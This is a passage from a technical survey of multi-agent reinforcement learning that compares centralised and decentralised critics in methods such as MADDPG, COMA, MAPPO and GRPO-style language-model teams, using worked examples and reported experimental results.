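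Hu and Wellman's experiments suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. The experiments used two grid games for two players, and the stage games that arose during learning violated the conditions in both. Learning still converged every time in the first game, which has one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. So the restriction on the stage games may matter less than whether there is only one set of equilibrium Q-values. Agents were also more likely to find a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning.

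Shoham and colleagues' more basic objection is that an equilibrium doesn't determine what an agent should do when the others aren't playing it. The optimal team value doesn't determine this either. At q = 0.2, agent 1 should leave, but neither the cooperative maximum nor the better of the two equilibria gives it a reason to do so.

### Knowing the values and still having to guess

Claus and Boutilier provide early evidence on how much fixed joint values help in practice. They used one-round games, in which joint values can't change, so the argument for observing actions applied fully. Yet joint-action learners had only a small advantage over independent learners in the matching game, because they still had to predict their partner. Claus and Boutilier attribute this advantage to how the agents explored. Agents were more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values, and the joint-action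 learners' estimates were further apart, so they were slightly more likely to choose the better action.

The limitation is easier to see in a harder game. Each agent has three actions. They earn 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty. Every other combination earns nothing. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the partner is still exploring at random. An agent's first and third actions then each earn (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average, while its second earns about 0.67. Both agents therefore gradually settle on their second action.

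Independent learners end up in this position without learning that better joint actions exist. Joint-action learners have a value of 10 in their tables for two of the joint actions, but they continue to earn 2 because each predicts that the other will choose the second action, and the second action is the best response to that.

Claus and Boutilier point out that predictions that average over a partner's whole record can also lag far behind its current behavior. At the two-step door, suppose agent 1 has watched 1,000 first moves at q = 0.2 when q jumps to 0.9. It should start pushing at once, but it will keep leaving for about another thousand episodes, until its estimate of q passes 0.55. If it counted only the last 100 episodes, it would switch after about fifty. They mention that limiting the history this way had considerable practical value in their first trials, but they give no figures.

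Claus and Boutilier claim as a theorem that both kinds of learner eventually reach an equilibrium if exploration decays suitably, and they give an informal argument for it. Shoham and colleagues treat the claim as a conjecture. Even if it holds, it would not guarantee a good equilibrium, and Claus and Boutilier warn that convergence may be too slow to be useful in complicated games.

An agent that learns joint values can explore with the best outcomes in mind, which an independent learner can't do. Claus and Boutilier tried three ways of doing this in the three-action game, with the penalty reduced to 10. The first rated each action by the best joint value it could lead to. It did poorly because the first and third actions both rated 10 and the agents had no way to agree on one. The second multiplied that best value by the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that its partner would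 make the matching choice. It reached a reward of 10 every time. The third averaged the best value with the ordinary expected value. It also reached 10 every time, and it lost less reward while learning. Ordinary exploration sometimes ended at 10 and sometimes at 2. The experiments were preliminary, but both successful methods combined the fixed values with a prediction of the partner's action, which the first method left out.

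Claus and Boutilier left games with several states for later work, but they noted that an agent that judges an action by the Q-values of the states it leads to is making an assumption about how well the agents will coordinate in those states. In the two-step door example, agent 1 may know exactly what a second joint push would earn but not whether it will happen.

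## Methods built on the argument: MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO

In 2017 two research groups published MADDPG and COMA, actor-critic methods with centralised critics. During training, the critic receives all agents' actions, while each actor receives only what its own agent will be able to observe after training.

Plain Q-learning doesn't fit this design, because it picks actions from the same values that it trains, so agent 1 would need to know its partner's push before choosing its own. (Value factorisation methods, of which QMIX is a well-known example, adapt Q-learning by building the joint value out of separate values that each agent can compute alone.)

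### MADDPG step by step

Lowe and colleagues give the stationarity identity as one motivation for MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions such as how hard to push. Agent i's actor is a neural network μᵢ that maps the observation oᵢ deterministically to an action. Each agent also has its own critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x contains all agents' observations and possibly other information about the state. Because the critics are separate, the agents can have different rewards, even opposed ones.

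Training repeats five steps:

1. Each agent computes an action from its own observation and adds random noise in order to explore.
2. The program stores the joint transition (x, x′, a₁, …, a_N, r₁, …, r_N), where x′ is what x becomes after the actions, in a replay buffer with room for a million.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and moves each critic's estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) towards the target y = rᵢ + γ Q′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N), where a′ₖ = μ′ₖ(o′ₖ) is the action that agent k's target policy picks from its next observation.
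4. It changes the parameters of each actor in the direction ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aᵢ, …, a_N), averaged over the batch. The second gradient is with respect to aᵢ, at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).
5. It moves the target networks Q′ and μ′, which are delayed copies of the critics and actors, 1% of the way towards the current ones.

In step 4, the gradient of Qᵢ measures how the critic's estimate would change if agent i acted slightly differently. If the estimate rises with a harder push, the actor learns to push harder. The delay in step 5 keeps the critic's target from changing abruptly. If a network stopped changing, its copy would close about 63% of the gap between them in 100 updates.

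Step 3 relies on the stationarity argument. If x determines the state, the stored reward and next state are a fair sample of what that joint action leads to, however old the transition is. For the second half of the target, the program computes the next actions with every agent's present target policy instead of taking them from the record, so the critic's values follow the current policies with a short delay.

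The actor's update in step 4 has a weakness that the identity doesn't fix. It recomputes agent i's own action but takes the other agents' actions from the buffer, where they may be very old. In the one-attempt door example, a push was worth 0.5 to agent 1 if the partner pushed too and −0.3 if it didn't, and holding back was always worth 0.1. Suppose 80% of the buffer comes from the early period, when the partner pushed with probability 0.2, and the rest from the late period, when that probability was 0.9. The partner then pushes in 34% of the stored transitions. On average, a push in those transitions is worth about −0.03, so an actor trained on them learns to hold back, even if the critic is exactly right about all four cases. But pushing is now the better choice, because it is worth 0.42 against the current partner. FACMAC, a 2021 extension of MADDPG that Amato describes, avoids this problem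 by drawing the other agents' actions from their current policies when it updates an actor.

### Inferred policies and ensembles

The critic's target requires the other agents' policies, which a simulator can supply but an opponent may not. Lowe and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which each agent learns a model of every other agent's policy. Each model is trained to assign high probability to the actions the other agent took, with a small bonus for entropy. It is updated with one learning step on the newest data before each critic update, and its predictions replace the true policy in the target. In a communication task, agents with these models succeeded as often as agents given the true policies and learned almost as fast, although the speaker's model of the listener remained fairly inaccurate. The variant still needs the other agents' observations and actions.

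A second variant deals with opponents that change after an agent has learned to beat them. Each agent has K sub-policies, each with its own replay buffer, and uses one chosen at random in each episode. An agent's opponents therefore meet several styles of play in training and can't specialise against one. This prepares agents for varied opponents instead of trying to hold the environment fixed.

The gains from ensembles ranged from small to substantial. In a chase game, single-policy predators touched single-policy prey 0.201 times per episode, but touched prey with two sub-policies 0.125 times. In a game where adversaries try to occupy a goal, giving them three sub-policies raised their time at the goal from 7.94 to 8.35 frames.

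### What the 2017 experiments found

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a two-dimensional world of moving particles and landmarks. In the cooperative communication task, a speaker observes which of three coloured landmarks is the target but can't move. A listener can move and receives the speaker's messages, but doesn't observe which landmark is the target. After 25,000 episodes, MADDPG listeners reached the target 84.0% of the time. DDPG listeners, whose critics had only their own agent's observations and actions, reached it 32.0% of the time. Four other single-agent methods scored between 13.6% and 24.8%. Their listeners typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

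Outdated replay data can't explain all of these failures, because REINFORCE stores no old transitions, has no critic, and still had the lowest score. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was inconsistent. A speaker that names the right colour still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way, so the reward doesn't show that the message was correct. The traditional policy gradient methods could learn a simpler version, where the listener only had to reconstruct the speaker's observation in a single step.

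In the physical deception task, a team tries to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark it is. The best strategy is to spread out and cover them all. Success means getting close to the target:

| Team's method | Adversary's method | Team / adversary success, two landmarks | Team / adversary success, four landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% / 39.2% | 81.5% / 28.3% |
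| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% / 16.4% | 69.6% / 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% / 59.0% | 35.7% / 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% / 38.6% | 18.4% / 35.8% |

The results were closer on other tasks. When three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, MADDPG had 44% fewer collisions per episode than DDPG (0.209 against 0.375), but the distance to the landmarks hardly changed. With six agents, it had only 14% fewer collisions (1.366 against 1.585). In predator-prey, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. But in a version with much faster prey, DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did (0.298 times per episode against 0.202).

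In a covert communication task, Alice sent Bob one of two messages while Eve listened in. Alice and Bob shared a random key that Eve lacked. When Alice and Bob used MADDPG and Eve used DDPG, Bob recovered 96.8% of the messages and Eve 44.4%, which is no better than guessing. When Alice and Bob used DDPG and Eve used MADDPG, Bob recovered 65.3% and Eve 64.3%, so the key gave Bob almost no advantage over Eve.

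MADDPG differs from DDPG mainly in what the critic receives, so these comparisons are good evidence that the extra input helped on most of the tasks. They are weaker evidence about why it helped, because receiving every agent's observations and actions gives the critic both fixed dynamics to learn from and information that an independent critic has to infer, such as the target's colour.

### The proposition about noisy gradients

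Lowe and colleagues had a second motive, noise in the gradient estimate, which would exist even if no policy ever changed. Suppose N agents play a single round in which each chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Lowe and colleagues state that a policy gradient estimated from one sample has a positive inner product with the true gradient with a probability proportional to 0.5 to the power N. When the inner product is positive, a small enough step along the estimate raises the expected reward.

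The proof in the MADDPG paper's appendix uses a reward of 1 if every agent chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. Let θᵢ be the probability that agent i chooses 1, initially 0.5. The one-sample gradient estimate for θᵢ is the reward times 2 if the agent chose 1, or times −2 if it chose 0. (The appendix has 1 and −1, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) If all the agents choose 1, the estimate correctly raises every θᵢ. The probability of this is 0.5 to the power N, or on average once in 4 rounds for two agents and once in 1,024 for ten. In all other rounds the estimate is zero, so the team learns nothing but doesn't move in the wrong direction either.

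As Lowe and colleagues note, the variance of the estimate falls as the team grows, because the estimate is nearly always zero. But its average falls faster, and with ten agents the standard deviation is about 32 times the average.

However, the proposition as printed has a different reward, which pays 1 whenever all the actions are equal, including when every agent chooses 0. The expected reward is then

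J = θ₁θ₂ ⋯ θ_N + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) ⋯ (1 − θ_N)

and its slope with respect to any one θᵢ, at the starting point where they all equal 0.5, is

0.5ᴺ⁻¹ − 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ = 0

The true gradient is zero because the contributions from "all 1" and "all 0" cancel. Every estimate therefore has an inner product of zero with it, so the probability in the proposition is zero for any number of agents. The proposition's result holds for the reward used in the proof but not for the one in the statement.

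Even with the proof's reward, a centralised critic doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a one-round game, the exact value of a joint action is its reward, so replacing the sampled reward with the critic's value doesn't change this kind of gradient estimate. The proposition doesn't cover MADDPG's actors, which follow the slope of the critic instead. Lowe and colleagues argue that the critic helps by removing the uncertainty about other agents' actions. That makes the value easier to learn, but training an actor also requires an estimate of how much its own action contributed.

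### COMA: what did one agent contribute?

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) introduced COMA at about the same time as MADDPG and focuses on credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to the team's result. COMA is for teams with a shared reward, so all the agents share one critic, Q(s, a). If each actor learned only from the team's result, an agent that chose a good action while its teammates were exploring badly would learn to avoid that action.

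An older remedy, called difference rewards, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken some default action. This usually takes extra simulations, and someone has to choose the default. COMA asks the critic instead. Agent i's advantage is

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, hᵢ is its own history, and a₋ᵢ is what the others actually did. The subtracted sum is the counterfactual baseline. It is the value the team could expect if agent i chose afresh from its policy while everyone else's action stayed the same.

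Suppose the four payoffs from the one-attempt door belong to the whole team, and agent 1 pushes half the time. If the partner pushes, the baseline is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.3, so agent 1 scores 0.2 for pushing and −0.2 for holding back. If the partner doesn't push, the baseline is −0.1 and the scores are reversed, so in both cases agent 1 gets credit for the action that suits the partner's actual move.

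The baseline adds no bias because it doesn't depend on agent i's action. Its expected contribution to the gradient is the baseline multiplied by Σ πᵢ ∇ log πᵢ. This sum equals Σ ∇πᵢ, which is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1.

In the proof's version of the N-agent game, the counterfactual baseline makes useful samples more common. If every agent but one chooses 1, the team earns nothing. But the critic's values show that the remaining agent could have earned the reward by choosing 1, so that agent's estimate now points in the right direction. The probability of a useful sample rises from 0.5ᴺ to (N + 1) × 0.5ᴺ. For ten agents, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to 11 in 1,024, so most samples are still not useful.

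COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each action of agent i, so one pass through the network gives all the values in the formula. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs. A network with a separate output for each joint action would need 100,000, which is impractical.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They cut each unit's view to its firing range. This made the task much harder. A simple hand-written rule, which runs into range and attacks one enemy at a time, won 98% of battles between teams of five marines with the full view but only 66% with the limited one. They ran 35 independent trials per method. The average shares of battles won at the end of training were:

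| Battle | Hand-written rule | Better of two independent critics | Central critic, V only | Central critic, Q and V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35% | 56% | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 66% | 63% | 67% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 70% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63% | 27% | 36% | 39% | 47% |

The method in the "Q and V" column has a joint-action critic like COMA's but subtracts the ordinary state value instead of the counterfactual baseline. The counterfactual baseline therefore added between 4 and 10 percentage points. Centralising the critic helped in every battle, but by very different amounts. In the last battle, COMA did worse on average than the hand-written rule, and only its best agents, at 65%, slightly beat it.

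These results provide little evidence about stationarity. COMA trains its critic on fresh data from the current policies, so it doesn't use the identity's main benefit, that old joint transitions stay valid. Its critic also received the true state instead of the agents' histories, which can bias the gradient when the agents' views are limited.

### MAPPO: a central critic without the actions

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a single-agent actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) applied it to teams in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* and called the version with a centralised critic MAPPO. When the agents are interchangeable, they share one actor network and one critic network.

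Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to the action taken, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Let A be the estimated advantage, which in its simplest form is r + γV(s′) − V(s). The actor is trained to maximise the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that the old policy chose half the time. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the new probability reaches 0.6. If its advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain by going below 0.4. The actor can therefore make several updates from one batch of data with less risk of a harmful jump.

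MAPPO's critic estimates V, so it doesn't take the agents' current actions as input. In the two-step door example, it would have to track the same fourteenfold rise in value as a critic given only agent 1's push. MAPPO also has no long-term replay buffer. So the stationarity identity explains very little of what MAPPO's critic does, although researchers still cite non-stationarity as the reason for using it. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate in a grid game, gives this reason for a critic that receives the whole grid's state.

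MAPPO still performed well in experiments. Yu and colleagues tuned MAPPO and MADDPG over equally large sets of settings and compared them on three of the particle tasks. MAPPO matched or beat MADDPG, and so did independent PPO, whose critic has no global information. In StarCraft, MAPPO with a pruned critic input had a median win rate at least as high as QMIX's in all 23 scenarios, with the largest gap being 88.3% against 9.4%.

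Amato wrote in September 2026 that MADDPG and COMA are no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform them. But the idea of a centralised critic has spread widely, and some form of MAPPO is still the most common way to use one.

### Teams of language models

Since 2025 researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train teams of large language models, and many have dropped the critic. The critic for a language model is usually another large network, so it takes up a lot of memory, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) adds that rewards arrive only at the end of a text. A critic also helps only if it is reasonably accurate, which *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes as hard to achieve in this kind of training.

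The usual replacement is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this to teams in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They avoided a centralised critic because such critics scale poorly to the enormous number of possible prompts and responses. In their method, MAGRPO, the team makes G attempts at a task, and every agent learns from the same advantage:

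A = R − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

where R is the team's total reward in one attempt and R₁ to R_G are the rewards in all of them. If four attempts earn 2, 3, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The average reflects the whole team's behaviour, as a centralised critic's estimate would. It can't go out of date, because every group comes from the current policies.

In one test, two small models each summarised the same online post, one briefly and one in detail, without seeing the other's text. After training, they earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 23.2% for untrained models working in parallel. The reward measured simple features such as length, shared vocabulary and linking words. The experiment shows that team training can work without a critic, but it included no critic-based method for comparison.

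Later work has mostly kept the group averages and changed how they assign credit. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) gives every agent the same group-based advantage and calls a centralised critic "expensive and unstable at LLM scale". *Dr. MAS* (2026) finds that one shared baseline can destabilise training when agents have different jobs, because some agents' rewards are regularly above the overall average and others' are regularly below it. It gives each agent a baseline from that agent's own rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses COMA's problem of turning a shared reward into a signal about one agent's influence, and also cites the cost and instability of critics. *DecArena* (November 2026) trains decentralised teams on groups of eight complete attempts per task.

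Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the centralised critic, building one for language models in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*. The critic receives the joint history of all the agents' prompts and responses, while each agent still writes from its own history alone. They compared it with decentralised critics and with MAGRPO. All three did about equally well on short writing tasks with frequent rewards. On coding tasks with rare rewards and on long tasks in Minecraft, the centralised critic did best, while MAGRPO needed many more samples and the decentralised critics struggled to converge.

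This is partly because long conversations require so much sampling. To compare K responses at every turn, the team has to continue the conversation from each of them, so the number of branches multiplies by K with each turn. Two agents that compare four joint responses at each turn must write 8 responses for a one-turn task and 680 for a four-turn task, by Liu and colleagues' formula. A critic can estimate the value of a conversation without playing out all its branches.

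Liu and colleagues say that decentralised critics have more trouble converging because of non-stationarity, since each critic receives only its own agent's history while the other agents' policies change. This is a sound reason to expect centralised critics to do better, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of steadier targets from the effect of having more information.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that the actor and critic have to infer the state of the task, and what the other agents know, from long written histories.

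## What a centralised critic does for the policies it trains

A centralised critic has an easier learning problem than a decentralised one. At the door, it learns separate values for pushing with and without the partner's help, while a decentralised critic has to learn one average that changes whenever the partner's habits do. But when Lyu and colleagues compared methods with centralised critics against decentralised versions of the same methods, most of the expected advantage for the policies disappeared. They list papers that credit centralised critics with faster, steadier or more cooperative learning, and point out that the leading methods with centralised critics were introduced without such a comparison.

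### The same gradient on average

They compare two actor-critic methods that differ only in the critic. In both, agent i chooses actions from its own history hᵢ, and each update changes its policy's parameters in proportion to

Q × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

A decentralised critic estimates Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), the value of agent i's own history and action, while a centralised critic estimates Q(h, a), the value of the joint history and joint action. The main theorem is that the expected policy update is the same in both cases.

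The theorem assumes that every critic already gives the exact value of the current policies, and that the data come from those policies rather than from a replay buffer. The critics must take histories as input, because a critic that receives only the true state can bias the gradient. The 2021 proof also cuts histories to a fixed length so that their frequencies converge. Lyu and colleagues remove this restriction in their 2024 extension by weighting each full history by its probability and its discount. They count MADDPG as a centralised-critic method, but the proofs don't cover it, since its actors follow the critic's gradient and train on replayed data.

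The proof depends on a relation between the two kinds of value:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The decentralised value is the average of the centralised value over the other agents' histories and actions, which agent i can't see. Lyu and colleagues show that this average satisfies the equation that defines the decentralised value, and with discounting that equation has only one solution. The factor ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) doesn't depend on what the other agents saw or did, so averaging over their histories and actions before multiplying by this factor gives the same result as averaging afterward.

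In the one-attempt door example, a push is worth 0.5 to agent 1 if the partner also pushes and −0.3 if the partner doesn't. When the partner pushes with probability 0.2, a decentralised critic values each push at −0.14. A centralised critic values one push in five, on average, at 0.5 and the others at −0.3, which also averages −0.14.

If the agents share a reward, this result still holds when they learn at the same time. The gradient of the team's expected reward with respect to all the agents' parameters is the list of their individual gradients. When each agent takes a small step along its own gradient, the team's expected reward therefore increases, whichever kind of critic supplied the values. Amato gives a related reason: fully decentralised methods often come close to centralised ones because their agents usually all learn with the same algorithm, at the same time, from the same joint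 data. Under suitable assumptions, the team converges to a local optimum. Agents with opposed rewards have no such guarantee, because a step that increases one agent's expected reward may reduce another's.

### The Climb Game

A local optimum can be far from the best one. In the Climb Game, which comes from Claus and Boutilier's 1998 paper, two agents choose one of three actions each and receive a shared reward:

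| | Agent 1 plays u1 | Agent 1 plays u2 | Agent 1 plays u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays u1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays u2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays u3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. Agent 1's decentralised critic then learns these values:

- u1: (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3
- u2: (−30 + 7 + 0)/3, or about −7.7
- u3: (0 + 6 + 5)/3, or about 3.7

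Agent 2's values are about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore shift towards u3 and away from u1, although u1 is their half of the best joint action. (The 2021 paper at one point prints 1.7 as agent 1's figure for u3, but that is agent 2's.)

A centralised critic soon learns the correct value of 11 for the pair (u1, u1). But agent 1's updates for u1 use the values 11, −30 and 0 equally often, so their average effect on its policy is the same as if u1 had a value of −6.3. This is called action shadowing, where the partner's current behaviour makes a good action look bad. If agent 2 divided its remaining choices equally between u2 and u3, it would have to play u1 about 65% of the time before u1 became agent 1's best choice. The corresponding threshold for agent 2 is about 61%, so neither agent has a reason to move towards u1 first.

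In 50 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled on (u3, u3), which pays 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found the joint action that pays 11. Lyu and colleagues call (u3, u3) a shadowed equilibrium, but it isn't an equilibrium under the game's payoffs. Agent 2 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to u2, and agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by also switching to u2. An agent that has almost stopped playing u2 gets very little gradient from it, so the runs probably ended before the agents could make these switches.

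The value of 11 would help if the update rule used it. In a similar game, Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners reached the best reward once their exploration considered the best joint values. COMA's counterfactual baseline can't have this effect, because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Lyu and colleagues suggest that future methods deliberately bias the policies towards the better joint outcomes a centralised critic has found.

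### Why the updates are noisier

The two methods agree on average, but individual updates differ. For any one parameter of agent i's policy, and apart from a positive constant, the variance of the update with a centralised critic exceeds the variance with a decentralised critic by

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) × (∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ))² ]

Neither factor can be negative, so the centralised critic's variance is equal or higher. The first factor measures how much the joint value varies when agent i's own history and action stay the same. A decentralised critic has already averaged this variation away. (The 2021 proof claims the inequality for every entry of the covariance matrix, which is wrong for the entries that relate two different parameters. The 2024 version limits it to the variances.)

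Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the Morning Game, in which agent 1 chooses the food for breakfast and agent 2 chooses the drink. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1, and the other two combinations give 0. If both agents choose at random, a decentralised critic assigns cereal a value of 1.5 and pickles 0.5. A centralised critic assigns cereal 3 with milk and 0 with vodka, and pickles 0 with milk and 1 with vodka.

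The centralised critic can learn its four values from one try of each combination, while the decentralised critic has to average rewards of 3 and 0 for the same food. But the actor can't see the drink, so the method still has to average over it. A decentralised critic does this as it learns, while a centralised critic moves the averaging into the actor's updates, which makes them noisier. In 200 trials per method, Lyu and colleagues found that the update for a given action varied within a trial with a centralised critic but not with decentralised critics.

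Baselines reduce the noise, and the Morning Game is small enough to calculate by how much. Let agent 1's policy have a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing cereal. At even odds, ∇ log π is 0.5 for cereal and −0.5 for pickles, and the expected update is 0.25 with either critic. The variance of the update is as follows:

| What the method subtracts from the critic's value | Decentralised critic | Centralised critic |
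|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| The average reward, which is 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| COMA's counterfactual baseline | Not applicable | 0.25 |

Subtracting the average lowers both variances by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. COMA's baseline lowers the variance further with the centralised critic because it takes the partner's drink into account, but some noise remains. Cereal still scores 1.5 with milk and −0.5 with vodka.

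More data also reduces the variance, since averaging over n independent samples divides it by n. Without a baseline, the centralised critic in this game needs 2.25 times as many samples as the decentralised one to give equally precise updates. The extra samples may be easy to collect in a fast simulator but difficult to collect on real robots.

### Other agents' actions and observations

The noise in the Morning Game, which Lyu and colleagues call multi-action variance, comes entirely from the other agent's random choice of action. When agents have different observations, a centralised critic's values also vary with what the other agents have seen. Lyu and colleagues call this multi-observation variance.

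Both occur in their Guess Game. Two agents each see a random bit and guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guesses are right, loses 10 if both are wrong, and otherwise earns nothing. A decentralised critic assigns every guess a value of 0, while a centralised critic, which receives both bits and both guesses, returns values of 10, 0 or −10, with a variance of 50.

Each right guess in effect adds 5 and each wrong one subtracts 5, so the 50 splits into two equal parts. The first 25 comes from agent 1's guess, which is right or wrong depending on agent 2's bit. The other 25 comes from agent 2's guess, as long as agent 2 guesses at random. If agent 2 settles on always guessing the same bit, agent 1's own bit determines whether that guess is right, so the second part disappears. The first part remains however long the agents train, because agent 1 never learns what agent 2 saw.

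In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, the agents could also earn a guaranteed reward of 5 if both chose a third action, and no pair of decentralised policies can do better on average. Agents with decentralised critics reliably learned to choose this action, but those with a centralised critic did so less reliably. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 made the problem worse, and training on larger batches reduced it.

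The noise can grow with the size of the team. Suppose each of ten agents randomly adds 1 to the team's reward or subtracts 1 from it. A centralised critic's value for one agent's action then has a variance of 9, all of it due to the other nine agents. COMA's baseline would remove this variance, because the other agents contribute the same amount whatever this agent does. A centralised critic's input also grows with each extra agent, while a decentralised critic's input can stay the same size, and similar agents can share a decentralised critic.

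### Which critic did better in experiments

Lyu and colleagues tested both kinds of critic on a wide range of cooperative tasks, with 20 runs per method unless they state otherwise:

| Task | What a good team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | Listens for the tiger, then opens the safe door together | Decentralised critics did better. With a centralised critic, agents opened an agreed door without listening |
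| Cleaner | Splits up to cover both paths through a maze | Decentralised critics did better. With a centralised critic, both agents took the longer path |
| Move Box | Carries a box to a far target worth 100, not a near one worth 10 | Both methods chose the near target |
| Antipodal, Cross and Find Treasure | Moves to its goals, with brief coordination on the way | Decentralised critics reached the best solution reliably. Some runs with a centralised critic struggled to |
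| Capture Target | Reaches a moving target's cell at the same moment | The centralised critic did relatively worse as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12 |
| Go Together, Merge, predator–prey, pushing small boxes, three easy StarCraft scenarios | Various | No clear difference |

The Move Box result fits the equal-gradient theorem. The far target gives a reward only if both agents head for it, so its value is low for an agent whose partner usually doesn't. The Climb Game poses the same coordination problem, but Move Box spreads it over many steps.

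Lyu and colleagues attribute the centralised critic's failures to noise in its updates. In Dec-Tiger, agents whose policies keep changing seldom open the safe door together, so the critic correctly estimates that listening isn't worthwhile. In the Cleaner maze, an agent that often strays from its path leaves ground uncovered, so both agents do better to take the path with more to clean. These explanations are plausible, but the direct measurement of gradient variance comes from the Morning Game. The results for the larger tasks show which method did better but don't establish the reason.

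Capture Target comes closest to a controlled test of the second kind of noise. Two agents chase a target on a grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent always sees its own position, but the target's position is blurred 30% of the time. A bigger grid gives each agent more possible observations, so the 2021 paper argues that it increases multi-observation variance "and nothing else". That claim is too strong, because a bigger grid also makes successful captures rarer early in training and gives the centralised critic many more joint histories to learn about. Either effect could widen the gap between the methods.

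The StarCraft result is also limited, because Lyu and colleagues used easy scenarios after both methods, in their plain form, failed on harder ones. The centralised critics of Foerster and colleagues did better than independent ones in StarCraft, but they received the true state, not just the other units' histories. Later results with PPO are closer to those of Lyu and colleagues. According to Amato, MAPPO and independent PPO typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks, although a MAPPO critic with hand-picked inputs can beat both.

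### When the critic lags behind the policies

Both theorems assume that every critic has converged to the correct values for the current policies. This assumption removes the problem centralised critics are meant to solve. While the policies are changing, neither kind of critic is exact, and the sizes of their errors may differ greatly.

Suppose both critics have converged at the one-attempt door while the partner pushes with probability 0.2, and this probability then jumps to 0.9. A push is now worth 0.42 on average, and holding back is still worth 0.1. The centralised critic's values of 0.5 and −0.3 are still right, and because the partner now helps with 90% of pushes, agent 1's updates immediately favour pushing. The decentralised critic still values a push at −0.14, so updates based on it favour holding back. With a learning rate of 0.01, its average estimate passes 0.1 only after 56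 more pushes, and an agent that has learned to hold back may take a long time to make them.

This example is the best case for a centralised critic because it has no later steps. When the agents' future behaviour matters, as in the two-step door example, a centralised critic's values also go out of date, though usually by less.

Lyu and colleagues accept this point and describe the choice of critic as a trade-off between bias and variance. In practice, they expect a decentralised critic to give more biased values, because it adapts slowly to new policies, and a centralised critic to give noisier updates. In their tasks, steady updates seemed to matter more than accurate values. Accurate values could matter more in a task where the partners' behaviour changes quickly.

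Their later results suggest that critics shouldn't be ranked by variance alone. In theory, a critic that takes both the joint history and the true state gives updates at least as noisy as those from either kind of history-based critic. It still does well on complicated tasks, which they attribute to its values being easier to learn. Amato says it is still unclear exactly why adding the state helps.

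The trade-off may also help explain why the centralised critic of Liu and colleagues did best on language-model tasks with rare rewards. In such tasks, each critic has few informative samples to learn from, so its value estimates are likely to have large errors.

Bias and variance also need different remedies. A larger batch reduces the noise from a centralised critic but does not correct the bias of a decentralised critic that is out of date. Updating the actors more slowly, or the critic more often between policy changes, reduces that bias. All of this assumes that the agents' data can be pooled during training. Where pooling is impractical, Lyu and colleagues recommend decentralised critics as the default.

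### When more information reduces the noise

In the variance theorem, the critic's value replaces the reward that followed an action. Many popular methods, including PPO, instead add up at least some of the rewards that followed and subtract the critic's value as a baseline. In these methods, a critic with more information can make the updates less noisy.

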